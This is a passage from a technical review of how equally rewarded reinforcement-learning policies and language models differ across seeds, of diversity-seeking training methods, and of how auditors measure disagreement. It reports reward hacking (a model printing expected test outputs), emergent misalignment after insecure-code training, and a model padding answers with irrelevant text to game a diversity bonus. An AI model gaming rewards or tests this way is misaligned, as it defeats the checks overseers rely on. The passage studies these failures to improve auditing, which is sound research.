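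The agents' disagreement showed that training had not settled what an agent should do when there is no yellow line. It did not show that the reward was wrong, since every agent earned it by going to the yellow line. The agents that chose gems had learned the wrong goal if the designers wanted lines, while the agents that chose lines had learned the wrong goal if the designers wanted yellow objects. If the designers had no preference, the difference was benign.

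### Identical until the task gets longer

Agents that seem to behave alike in training may already differ in ways that a limited number of trials has missed. Gross and colleagues ruled this out for a simulated taxi that must complete five jobs before it runs out of fuel. They trained 100 networks with different seeds to imitate an optimal policy, then used a program to calculate exactly which states each network could reach and how likely it was to reach them. Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved identically and always finished all five jobs.

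The 82 networks differed internally. The researchers ranked each network's inputs by how strongly they affected its decisions. Some networks, for example, relied more on the fuel level and others more on the taxi's position. The researchers then took five networks that had behaved identically but had different input rankings, and increased the number of jobs. The table gives the probability that each network completes all the jobs.

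| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |

With seven jobs, the networks' success rates range from 0% to 100%. With nine, every network always fails, so the rates are the same again. A stress test can therefore miss differences between the networks if it is too hard or too easy.

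An optimal policy still completes ten jobs every time. Gross and colleagues also examined a looser policy that allowed any action chosen by at least one of the five networks, and found that some way of choosing among those actions completed all ten jobs with certainty. At least one network chose the right action at each step even when every network failed on its own, but picking out those actions required a formal description of how the environment works.

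These networks learned by imitation, without a reward. But all 82 would score the same under a reward for completing five jobs, so their scores would not show which of them could handle seven.

### Language models since 2025

Most of the earlier work used small networks or simple games. Researchers have since retrained many language models with new seeds, and the results are mixed.

*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, all tiny by today's standards. Accuracy was generally consistent among models of the same size, except for two runs whose training had also shown sudden jumps in error. But the models often chose different answers to the same multiple-choice questions. Their agreement settled at about 0.5 on Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two models would agree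 on 25% of questions by chance, a score of 0.5 means they agree on about 63%.

Later training adds variation too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe on the same data with new seeds and found that results varied between runs about twice as much as the usual error bars suggest, because those bars cover only the choice of test questions. A difference between two recipes means little until researchers know how much results vary between runs of the same recipe.

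Seed variation can also obscure differences between rewards. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model by reinforcement learning to optimise either accuracy or faithful reasoning, using three seeds for each objective. On its measure of behavioural dependence, the accuracy runs scored 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, so even the direction of the effect depended on the seed. The faithfulness runs scored 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. The two averages differ by about 0.06, while the accuracy runs alone span 0.18. With only one run per objective, a researcher could easily mistake seed variation for an effect of the reward.

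*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found much more stable results for models trained to write code. It compared three rules for which tests to keep in training, again with three seeds each. The share of problems solved had a standard deviation across seeds of less than 0.5 percentage points for 32-billion-parameter models and about 0.7 to 1 point for 7-billion-parameter models. Changing the rule had a much larger effect than changing the seed, and the trade-off between different kinds of failure was the same across seeds.

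These two results are compatible if the seed mainly affects behaviour that the reward does not measure. Tests of code directly measure whether a program works, which leaves less for the seed to affect. In *Why2Speak*, scores varied much less under the faithfulness objective than under the accuracy objective, though three runs of each are too few to be sure. The older BERT experiments also fit this explanation. Five copies of the model differed more in how often they favoured stereotypes than in how well they recognised sensible sentences, which is close to what they were trained to do. If this pattern holds widely, designers could use disagreement between seeds to find things the reward leaves out, but they would still have to decide whether those things matter.

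Seeds can also affect emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a language model behave badly in unrelated situations. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models with two seeds each. They used a 10-point alignment scale to compare versions trained on insecure code with versions trained on secure code. Two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three did so with only one seed.

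The three mixed results may exaggerate the role of chance. Llama-3.1-70B lost points with both seeds, 0.99 with one and 2.06 with the other, though only the larger loss was statistically significant.

The timing of the change gives clearer evidence. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment came at step 24 of 40 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. If designers had stopped both runs at step 20, one model would probably have passed the alignment test and the other would have failed.

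Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also varied the learning schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned. They found no strong examples. Their search covered one narrow task, but it suggests that some training data push nearly every run towards the same flaw.

Reward hacking can be just as repeatable. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to pass programming tests. The instructions explicitly allowed it to recognise the example inputs and print the expected outputs. When such shortcuts weren't penalised, 82% to 91% of passing solutions used them, averaged across seeds. Retraining with a new seed would usually have produced another model that cheated.

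A mild penalty made the outcome less predictable. Jiang and colleagues compared two cheating detectors whose penalties could at most cancel the reward for passing. Across 16 pairs of runs, cheating averaged 30% of passing solutions with the first detector and 39% with the second. But results varied so much between seeds that the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 36 points less cheating with the first detector to 18 points more.

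A penalty ten times as strong nearly eliminated cheating, but the runs then differed in other ways. After 240 training steps with the first detector, two runs passed the tests on 35% and 33% of attempts, always without cheating, but one returned an empty file on 5% of attempts and the other on 22%. A third run returned an empty file on 98% of attempts and passed the tests on only 2%. Because the third run was failing at the task, only the first two resemble the equally rewarded policies whose disagreement might be evidence about the reward.

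## How are policies trained to differ while keeping their reward?

Retraining with a new random seed often reaches the same few policies again. Several methods avoid this by rewarding each policy for behaving unlike the others. Researchers built most of these methods to help robots explore or cope with damage, but an auditor wants a similar set of policies, which all earn a high reward in different ways.

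### Skills that a classifier can tell apart

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, dropped the task reward altogether. Their method, DIAYN, trains one network to act out several policies, which they call skills. At the start of each run, a program picks a skill z at random, and the network follows it until the run ends. A classifier looks at each state s along the way and estimates q(z|s), the probability that the agent is following skill z. The agent's reward is

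log q(z|s) − log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of picking z in the first place. With five equally likely skills, the agent earns log 1 − log 0.2 ≈ 1.6 in a state that gives the skill away completely, and nothing in a state that leaves the classifier guessing. The classifier gets better at recognising the skills while the skills become easier to recognise.

DIAYN also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible. In full, it maximises

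H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S, Z),

where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and Z, S and A stand for the skill, the state and the action. The first term is largest when all skills are equally likely, the second favours states that reveal the skill, and the third favours random actions. A skill that moves at random but remains recognisable must stay well away from the states that other skills visit.

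Eysenbach and colleagues trained a simulated running robot, the half cheetah, without any task reward. It learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. They meant this as practice for an agent that did not yet have a task. Most of these skills would not help an auditor, who needs policies that also earn a high reward. The researchers also warn that a slight difference between states is enough to tell two skills apart. For example, two delivery robots could earn the full bonus by taking the north corridor, one along the left wall and the other along the right.

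### Paying for difference only near the best reward

*One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar et al., 2020) combined DIAYN's bonus with a task reward to help an agent trained in only one version of its environment cope with later changes to it. The method, SMERL (structured maximum-entropy reinforcement learning), aims to give the agent several ways to do the task, so that it can switch when one fails, as a person who remembers several paths through a forest can when the shortest is blocked.

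SMERL maximises the mutual information between a policy's number, z, and the path it takes, which is how much the path reveals about which policy produced it. It does so subject to

J(π_z) ≥ J(best) − ε for every z,

which is the condition for belonging to the near-optimal set. To apply it, the researchers first trained an ordinary agent and took its return as J(best). They then trained the whole set of policies on the reward

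r(s, a) + c × 1[J(π_z) ≥ J(best) − ε] × [log q(z|s) − log p(z)].

The middle factor is 1 when the policy's return is within the tolerance and 0 otherwise, and c sets the size of the bonus. A policy therefore earns only the task reward while its return is too low.

Suppose three delivery robots train this way with a tolerance of 0.5. The best route earns 9.2, so a robot gets the bonus if it earns at least 8.7. It can waste up to five steps and still get the bonus, but it cannot skip the parcel. One way for all three to be fully recognisable is to each take a different corridor, which sends one of them into the vase, a route that ordinary training would find only by chance.

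In a simple navigation task, nearly all paths from ordinary training ran straight to the goal, while six SMERL policies took distinct routes. Kumar and colleagues also trained five policies for the half cheetah, then pushed one of its joints with increasing force. The rewards were negative because they measured the distance left to the goal, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
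|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86.3 | −87.2 | −133.1 | −77.0 | −72.3 |
| 300 | −222.7 | −357.0 | −397.9 | −1,238.7 | −424.1 |
| 500 | −868.9 | −528.3 | −283.7 | −1,196.3 | −669.5 |
| 900 | −1,249.3 | −1,238.3 | −1,425.1 | −1,264.4 | −1,282.5 |

Without any force, Policy 5 did best and Policy 3 did worst, but Policy 5 was second worst at a force of 300 and Policy 3 was best at 500. These results come from a single seed, but they show why one high training score is little evidence of how a policy will handle a change. Training also doesn't guarantee that the policies stay within the tolerance. The researchers set it at 10% of the ordinary agent's return, yet with no force the best and worst policies were 61 points apart, far more than a tenth of either score. An auditor should therefore measure the returns again after training before calling the policies equally good.

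Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, measured the difference between policies directly, without a classifier. DOMiNO stands for Diversity Optimization Maintaining Near Optimality. It looks for the most diverse set of policies in which every policy i satisfies

d_i · r ≥ α v*,

where d_i is the policy's occupancy measure, v* is the best average reward and α is a fraction. Setting α to 0.9 is the same as choosing a tolerance of 10% of the best reward.

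To measure diversity, DOMiNO compares policies by their features, as Abbeel and Ng did. If φ(s, a) lists the features of a state and action, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and μ_i is policy i's average of that list, the diversity of the set is

½ Σ min ‖μ_i − μ_j‖²,

where the sum runs over the policies and the minimum picks out each one's nearest neighbour. Policy i's bonus for an action is φ(s, a) · (μ_i − μ_k), where k is that neighbour. This is Abbeel and Ng's reward for imitating an expert with the sign reversed, so it pushes policies apart.

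Suppose the delivery robot's features count parcels, steps and broken vases. Averaged over eight steps, the features are (1/8, 1, 0) for the north route and (1/8, 1, 1/8) for the middle route. If these two routes are nearest neighbours, the robot on the middle route gets a bonus of 1/8 of a point for each vase it breaks, so DOMiNO would reward behaviour that the proxy reward ignores. If the features didn't count vases, the two averages would be identical and the bonus would be zero.

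A second version lets users choose how far apart the policies should be by adding an attractive force, modelled on the forces between atoms. It multiplies the bonus by 1 − (ℓ/ℓ₀)³, where ℓ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and ℓ₀ is the target distance. The multiplier is 7/8 at half the target distance, zero at the target, and negative beyond it, which pulls the policies back together.

DOMiNO enforces the reward limit by adjusting the weight on each policy's task reward. The weight rises when the policy earns too little. When the policy earns enough, the weight falls and diversity counts for more. The first policy trains on the task reward alone, and its score serves as v*. The researchers also tried one fixed weight for all policies, but the results tended to jump straight from high diversity and poor performance to low diversity and good performance.

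With α set to 0.9 and a reward for keeping a simulated walker's body high, DOMiNO found ten ways to stand. Some policies stood on both legs, some stood on one with the other lifted forwards or backwards, and others spread their legs or stamped. The researchers then altered the walker or its surroundings, tried each policy ten times and kept the best. After large changes, the chosen policy earned about 1.5 to 2 times as much reward as a single policy trained in the ordinary way.

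DOMiNO rewards policies for differing, so finding ten ways to stand is even weaker evidence of a misspecified reward than disagreement between random seeds. It is more useful to check whether any of the policies does something the designers would object to.

### Filling a grid with different behaviours

Quality-diversity search comes from evolutionary computing, which improves solutions by making random changes and keeping the best results. The best-known version is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, designed to show engineers how performance varies across a range of designs. It works as follows:

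1. The user chooses a performance score and a behaviour descriptor, which is a short list of measurements such as a robot's height and weight.
2. The program divides the range of each measurement into intervals, which produces a grid of cells.
3. It generates some random solutions, tests them and puts each one in the cell that matches its measurements.
4. It picks an occupied cell, makes a randomly altered copy of the solution there and tests the copy.
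5. The copy takes the cell that matches its own measurements if that cell is empty or if the copy outperforms the current occupant. The program then returns to step 4.

MAP-Elites returns the best solution found in each cell. It sets no reward tolerance, so some of these solutions may perform badly, and an auditor would have to discard those with low rewards. Some cells may also stay empty because no solution fits them or because the search didn't find one.

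Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used the method in *Robots that can adapt like animals* to prepare a six-legged robot for injury. The descriptor was the share of time each leg spent on the ground, divided into five intervals per leg, giving 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. The search filled about 13,000 of them with different gaits. When the robot lost a leg, its standard hand-designed gait reached 0.04 metres per second, but by trying promising gaits from the grid, the robot found one with a median speed of 0.21 metres per second. It recovered in less than two minutes from every kind of damage tested.

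*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) reports that the search filled the cell for walking with no feet on the ground, which the researchers had assumed would stay empty. The robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Nobody had listed this behaviour in advance, but it showed up in the grid because the descriptor included foot contact.

### Searching for faults and exploits

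Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to auditing. They kept a trained policy fixed and searched for starting conditions that made it fail in different ways. They argue that engineers learn less from many examples of the same car crash than from a few different failures. In their version of MAP-Elites, each solution is a starting condition, its cell depends on how the policy behaves from there, and a lower reward counts as better because the aim is to find failures.

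The experiments tested policies for landing a spacecraft, walking on two legs and driving a taxi around a grid. Each search method ran 5,000 tests, with ten seeds and a grid of 50 by 50 cells. MAP-Elites found 30% more faults than random testing for the walker, up to 206% more for the lander and up to 12% more for the taxi. The faults it found for the lander also covered 189% more types of behaviour, but variety did not increase significantly for the other two tasks.

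Even the lander's result depends on how variety is measured. The descriptor recorded where the craft first touched the ground and how fast it was falling. The failures were diverse by that measure, but the craft's final positions were up to 30% less spread out than in random testing. The researchers suggest that the craft touched down in many places and then often hit the same edge of the landscape.

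These tests relied on a definition of failure, such as the lander crashing or the taxi hitting a wall, so they can reveal new ways to fail by that definition but not a standard that the designers forgot. They also compare runs of one policy, while the warning sign discussed here comes from comparing several policies.

In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) at the games company Electronic Arts searched for behaviour that designers might not want but could not define in advance. The company's human testers look for exploits, which are ways of scoring that work unintentionally well, against the computer-controlled goalie in the ice hockey game NHL 26. The researchers trained agents to score against this goalie, mainly by rewarding goals, so an exploit earned a high reward even if the designers disliked it.

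They first trained 20 agents with different seeds. Nine learned to take a snapshot from the left of the goal and eleven learned a backhand shot from the right. Disagreement between seeds would have shown the testers only those two patterns.

The researchers' method, RAID, trains agents one after another and withholds the reward for strategies that earlier agents have learned. After training each agent, the program records its average shot position and most common type of shot over 100 goals. Later agents get no reward for using the same type of shot within 2 metres of that position. Over ten rounds, RAID found both of the original patterns and eight more. The researchers showed the results of their first run to the game's developers, and six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours.

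This is good evidence that a deliberate search can find unwanted high-reward behaviour that retraining misses. The ten rounds took only 14 hours on a single computer. But RAID could not distinguish an exploit from a legitimate way to score, so people still had to review each strategy. It also did not find the same strategies every time, so an exploit's absence from a second run did not prove that the developers had fixed it.

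### Choosing the tolerance, descriptor and number of policies

All these methods leave important choices to the user. The first is how much reward a policy may give up. Zahavy and colleagues found that a lower α produced more diverse policies. If α is too low, however, the policies no longer earn nearly the same reward. RAID kept any strategy that scored on at least 10% of attempts, even though training could continue until an agent reached a 90% scoring chance. Its strategies are useful to testers, but many are not near-optimal in the usual sense.

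A tolerance chosen for one purpose may not suit another. Kumar and colleagues tried tolerances of 10%, 20% and 30% and kept the one that best helped the half cheetah get past an obstacle. An auditor might prefer a looser limit, since a harmful policy can earn slightly less than the best one. Percentage tolerances can also fail when returns are negative. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) notes that DOMiNO's rule assumes a positive return. If the best return is −100, an α of 0.9 sets the minimum at −90, which no policy can achieve.

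If DOMiNO's first policy earned enough reward by tampering, the limit would be too high for any honest route to meet, and the search could return only different ways of tampering.

The second choice is what to count as a difference. Suppose a designer runs MAP-Elites on the delivery robot and describes each policy only by its number of steps. The north and middle routes both take 8 steps, so they share a cell, which keeps whichever the search finds first. If the middle route, which breaks the vase, were one step shorter, it would get its own cell, but nothing on the grid would mark it as harmful. A descriptor that counts broken vases would separate the two routes, but the designer would have to think of vases in advance, as with any listed feature.

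The descriptor matters less when the goal is robustness. Cully and colleagues got similar results with six measurements chosen at random from a list of 63, probably because an injured robot needs only one gait that still works. The choice of descriptor can matter more when testing for faults. Mazouni and colleagues also tried Novelty Search, which ignores performance and looks only for new behaviour. It found 90% more faults than random testing with one descriptor for the walker, and about 20% fewer with another. MAP-Elites was steadier and beat random testing with all four descriptors.

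The descriptor for the hockey agents also had gaps. Some agents scored without shooting, which the researchers had not expected, and the program at first failed to record those strategies. Another agent shot from two places depending on where it started. About a third of its shots fell outside the 2-metre circle around its average position, so the next agent could still earn a reward for copying those shots. Even so, Fuchs and colleagues prefer a simple descriptor to a more general measure because game testers can understand and adjust it, for instance by widening the circle to 4 metres.

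The third choice is the number of policies. Two delivery robots can earn the full SMERL bonus by going north and south, so neither would gain by trying the middle corridor. Adding a third robot makes it more likely that one will break the vase, but doesn't guarantee it, because two of the three could share the north corridor and keep to opposite walls. Kumar and colleagues prove that SMERL covers the whole near-optimal set only if it trains at least as many policies as there are deterministic policies in that set. An environment with just 10 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰, or about a million, deterministic policies. Only some of these are near-optimal, but the five or six policies that the researchers trained are still a tiny sample. They don't establish how many policies a given task needs.

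More policies also make the search harder. DOMiNO had more trouble keeping a large set diverse. In SMERL, the bonus size that worked best for ten policies produced no diversity in sets of other sizes. In RAID's longest run, the first ten agents all passed the 10% scoring limit, but 11 of the next 20 fell short. The researchers stopped there, after 48 hours, because new strategies had become rare.

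### Gaming the diversity bonus

A diversity bonus is itself a proxy reward, and policies can exploit it. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on school maths problems. The model earned a reward for each correct final answer and a bonus when several responses to the same problem differed in meaning. The researchers calculated the bonus by converting each response into a list of numbers and taking the determinant of the matrix of similarities between these lists. For two responses with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0 if they mean the same and 1 if they are unrelated.

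The model learned to solve the problem correctly and then add irrelevant text. In one example, it worked out that a girl had 110 coins and then started a problem about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5. The program that checked answers ignored the added text, so the model could make its responses look different without losing reward.

The researchers tried to fix this by shrinking the bonus for responses that had little to do with the original problem. The model then added text only superficially related to it. For example, after correctly adding up a man's lunch breaks, it made up a new problem about how long he walked his dog. The gaming stopped when the researchers replaced the answer check with a reward model that judged the whole response. They acknowledge that needing such a reward model limits their method, because training for reasoning often relies on simple answer checks.

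The added text was useless to anyone who wanted different ways of solving a problem, but it revealed an omission, because the answer check did not reward relevance. A diversity bonus encourages a policy to vary in ways that the reward doesn't measure, because those are the easiest ways to differ without losing reward.

A bonus can also reward less variety than its designers intended. Chen and colleagues asked models to recommend a city to visit and sampled 100 answers from each. A model trained only for quality chose Tokyo 97 times. A second model, trained with a bonus for the average distance between pairs of answers, chose New Orleans or Asheville 85 times, because two widely separated groups of answers are enough to make that average high. A third model, trained with the determinant bonus, named 11 cities, but three of them made up 86 of its 100 answers.

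## How is disagreement measured, and how many policies and tests does it take?

The simplest way to measure disagreement is to put two policies in the same state and compare how likely they are to take each action. Designers can also compare the states the policies visit, the outcomes they produce, or their scores under a reward not used in training. These measures can rank the same policies differently, and all depend on testing enough policies in enough situations.

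### Comparing actions in the same state

Suppose robot A always leaves the mail room by the north corridor. Robot B goes north 90% of the time and takes the middle corridor, where it breaks the vase, the other 10%. The total-variation distance between their choices is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each corridor, or (0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.1.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence instead compares each robot's probabilities, P and Q, with their average, M = (P + Q) / 2:

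JS = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when the robots never choose the same action. Here the average is 95% north and 5% middle, so the two sums are

- robot A: 1 × log₂(1/0.95) ≈ 0.074
- robot B: 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.95) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.05) ≈ −0.070 + 0.100 = 0.030

and the divergence is half their total, about 0.052. The Hellinger distance, in the squared form used by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, is ½ Σ (√P − √Q)², which comes to about 0.051.

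Suppose two robots use only the harmless corridors. One goes north 60% of the time and south 40%, and the other splits evenly. Their total-variation distance is also 0.1, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence is only 0.007 and the Hellinger distance 0.005. These last two measures give extra weight to an action that one policy never takes, which is useful in an audit because a new kind of behaviour is often more worrying than a shift between familiar ones. But if robot B's occasional detour were through the harmless south corridor, all three measures would have the same values as in the vase example.

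Small differences in action can also lead policies to visit different states. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves that the total-variation distance between the states two policies visit is at most γ / (1 − γ) times their average action distance, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 99, so an average action distance of 0.001 could move almost 10% of a policy's discounted time to different states.

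Small differences in action can lead to large differences in outcome, as with a simulated insulin pump in *Correlated Proxies*. Its proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin, and the trained policy tended to give slightly less insulin than the base policy did. The patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range, even though the policy's actions stayed close to the base policy's. Penalising differences in action gave a median true reward of −74,800, slightly worse than the base policy's −72,600. Penalising differences in occupancy raised the median to −47,600.

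For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, because the reply doesn't affect any later state. They can differ when a model holds a long conversation or uses tools.

Action distances can also exaggerate the difference between policies. In *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, Fu, Du and colleagues (2023) give the example of a football team with an idle player far from the ball. If that player starts acting at random, the action distance is large, but the team's strategy hasn't changed.

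### Whose states should the comparison use?

An average action distance depends on which policy's states go into the average. Suppose robots A and B act identically in the north corridor, but A would turn back if someone put it in the middle corridor. If a designer averages over the eight steps A takes, the robots differ only at the mail room door, by 0.1, so the average is 0.1 / 8 = 0.0125.

If the designer follows B instead, 10% of runs enter the middle corridor and spend seven more steps there, each with a distance of 1. The average is then (0.1 + 0.1 × 7) / 8 = 0.1, eight times as large. Following only the well-behaved policy can therefore hide most of what the other policy does.

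Pan and colleagues measure the distance between an unknown policy and a trusted one in the states that the unknown policy reaches. In their traffic simulation, they measure it every ten steps and take either the mean or the range over the run. The range can highlight a brief deviation that the mean would dilute. They use these distances to detect misaligned policies, but accuracy varies widely between tasks.

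When neither policy is trusted, it makes sense to compare them in the states that each one reaches. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) run one agent and check what the other would do in each state. They then swap the roles, because the agent in control determines which states come up.

### Comparing where policies go

The distance between occupancy measures doesn't require choosing states on which to compare the policies, because each policy contributes its own. It also captures the insulin pump's drift. But nobody can calculate it directly for a large environment, so *Correlated Proxies* trains a second network to tell one policy's states and actions from the other's, and estimates the distance from that network's output. This estimation adds another source of error.

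Occupancy distance also doesn't account for how similar two states are. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with routes from the top left to the bottom right of a five-by-five grid. One route follows the upper edge. Two others share none of its intermediate squares, so both are at the same occupancy distance from the first, even though one stays near the upper edge.

They suggest measuring how far apart the visited states are. On the same grid, two routes run close to the diagonal and a third follows the edge. One action-based measure puts the distance between the two diagonal routes at 1/2 and the distance from a diagonal route to the edge route at 1/8. A measure based on the distance between squares gives 5.7 and 11.3, which matches a person's judgment that the edge route is the more different one. Someone still has to define the distance between states, and a definition that uses only the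 robot's position won't reflect whether the vase is broken.

A large distance from a trusted policy may also mean that a policy has improved. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests whether occupancy distance can separate improvement from hacking. In each of four gridworlds, the researchers trained a safe policy, one that hacked the observed reward and one that optimised the true reward. They then looked for a weight λ at which

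observed reward − λ × distance from the safe policy

would rank the truly better policy above the other two. In many cases no such weight existed.

For example, suppose the safe policy earns 10, the better policy earns 12 at a distance of 0.4, and the hacking policy earns 15 at a distance of 0.5. λ must be below 2 / 0.4 = 5 to rank the better policy above the safe one, but above 3 / 0.1 = 30 to rank it above the hacking policy.

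### Comparing outcomes and held-out rewards

Many disagreements don't matter because the policies soon end up in the same place, as when one car overtakes on the left and another on the right. Amitai and Amir filter these out by letting each agent follow its own policy after a disagreement, for five steps in the game Frogger and ten in a driving simulation. They then rank each disagreement by the difference in value between the two final states, where a state's value is the sum of both agents' estimates. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) also compares the states that two policies reach a set number of steps after they disagree.

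The agents' estimates are a weak guide to misspecification because the agents learned them from the proxy reward. If that reward ignores vases, both delivery robots will assign the same value to arriving by the north corridor as to arriving by the middle one. The ranking would then put the broken vase last. Counting a specific outcome, such as broken vases, solves this problem, but only if someone thinks to count it.

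Designers can also score the policies under a held-out reward r′, one not used in training. Policies i and j then differ in score by (d_i − d_j) · r′. For the delivery robot, a held-out reward that penalises a broken vase would break the tie between the north and middle corridors.

Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern in their traffic simulation when they let a policy control a car's acceleration more finely. The proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell, so monitoring only the proxy would have missed the change. But a held-out reward reveals only the omissions it corrects, and several written by the same people may all leave out the same thing.

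None of these measures can separate policies that behave identically wherever the designers test them, such as the 82 taxi networks that Gross and colleagues found.

### How many policies?

If each training run has a probability p of producing some behaviour, and the runs are independent, then n runs produce it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose each delivery robot is equally likely to settle on any of the three corridors. With five robots, the probability that at least one breaks a vase is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%. With eight, it is above 95%. All five robots choose the same corridor only about 1% of the time, so a designer will probably see them disagree before having good odds of seeing a broken vase.

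Finding rare behaviours takes far more runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found one agent in 512 with an unusual preference for white gems. If 1/512 is the true rate, 100 runs have about an 18% chance of producing such an agent, and a 95% chance requires about 1,530 runs. On one graphics processor, 1,530 runs would take about six weeks in their simplified maze, at 40 minutes each, and about seven years in the original maze, at 40 hours each. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider such experiments infeasible for the largest AI models.

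A single case also gives a poor estimate of the rate. One agent in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 92 (95% confidence interval). The number of runs needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one such agent could be as low as 275 or as high as 60,000.

If a behaviour never appears in n runs, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, so 100 runs without the behaviour are still consistent with a rate of about 3%. This limit applies only to policies that the same training procedure can produce.

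### How many tests?

Each policy also needs enough tests for its unusual behaviour to appear. Suppose one policy in 512 has a flaw, and the flaw shows up in one test in 1,000. Training 1,530 policies and running 3,000 tests on each would give about a 94% chance of finding it, but would take about 4.6 million tests in all. If the environment is small and has a formal description, a program can check every state a policy can reach, as Gross and colleagues did.

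Language models are much harder to test thoroughly. Evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). By the 3/n rule, a model that handles 1,000 queries without a failure could still have a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3 million failures per billion queries.

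Jones and colleagues get more information from each query by estimating the probability that it triggers a given behaviour, even when that probability is tiny. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities in the test set to the much larger number of queries expected in use. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

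This method requires test queries that resemble those in real use and a definition of the behaviour. If an auditor already knows how two models differ, it could help them estimate how often the difference will matter. It would be much less helpful for finding a difference that nobody has described.

### One odd corridor among a thousand

Shihab and colleagues calculate how many tests an auditor needs when equally rewarded policies differ in only one hidden place. They first measure how varied the near-optimal policies are, using the occupancy Rashomon capacity, log₂ K. K is the smallest number of reference behaviours such that every near-optimal policy is within a total-variation distance of 1/H of at least one of them. H = 1 / (1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter under the discount factor γ. A capacity of 10 bits corresponds to 1,024 reference behaviours.

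The main example is the environment in which every action earns 1 point, so all policies tie. It has M long branches, and the agent enters one at random. There are M policies, and policy i takes action 1 on branch i and action 0 on all the others. With 1,000 branches, the occupancy distance between any two policies is only about 0.0013.

The auditor knows all this but not which of the M policies is in use. With each query, the auditor picks a state and receives the policy's exact action probabilities there. If the answer on branch j is action 0, the auditor has ruled out policy j and learned nothing else.

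After n queries on different branches, the auditor has found the odd branch with probability n/M. Otherwise M − n candidates remain, and a guess is right with probability 1 / (M − n). The total chance of success is

n/M + (M − n)/M × 1/(M − n) = (n + 1)/M.

With 1,000 policies, a two-thirds chance of success takes 666 queries. Changing the order of the queries doesn't help, because each answer rules out at most one candidate until the auditor finds the odd branch. More generally, if each query can distinguish at most b candidates from the usual response, the chance of success with n queries and M candidates is at most (nb + 1)/M.

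Comparing two of these policies directly is only somewhat easier. They disagree on two of 1,000 branches, so an auditor who queries both policies on the same branches must check 423 to have a two-thirds chance of seeing any disagreement.

These figures assume that each query returns exact probabilities. An auditor who sees only one sampled action per query has to query the same place repeatedly. Shihab and colleagues prove that detecting whether any of M places is abnormal then takes on the order of M/β samples, where β is the average information that one sample from the abnormal place provides.

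In the researchers' example, a normal place produces a certain action half the time, and the one abnormal place produces it slightly more often. With 64 places and a probability of 58% at the abnormal one, their theoretical formula gives about 10,000 samples, ignoring a constant factor. At 54%, it gives 40,000, because halving the difference from 50% quadruples the number of samples. For a practical search in the 58% case, the researchers more conservatively allow about 208,000 samples.

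The formula was also applied to trained policies that steer a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. A policy might have a planted change in its actions at any of 80 places. The formula gave a scale of 4,000 samples for a small change and 160 for one five times as large. An auditor can therefore find a large change with fairly few samples, even without knowing where it is.

### When many policies are easy to audit

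Shihab and colleagues stress that a large number of near-optimal policies does not by itself make auditing hard. They compare their positive control, the hidden branches, with a negative control in which an agent crosses a square grid by any shortest path. The number of shortest paths grows exponentially with the size of the grid, but the auditor can follow the policy's path from the first square, asking at each square which way the policy goes next.

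| Environment | Equally good policies | Capacity in bits | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden branches | 128 | 7 | 115 |
| Hidden branches | 1,024 | 10 | 921 |
| 6 × 6 grid | 252 | 8.0 | 10 |
| 8 × 8 grid | 3,432 | 11.7 | 14 |

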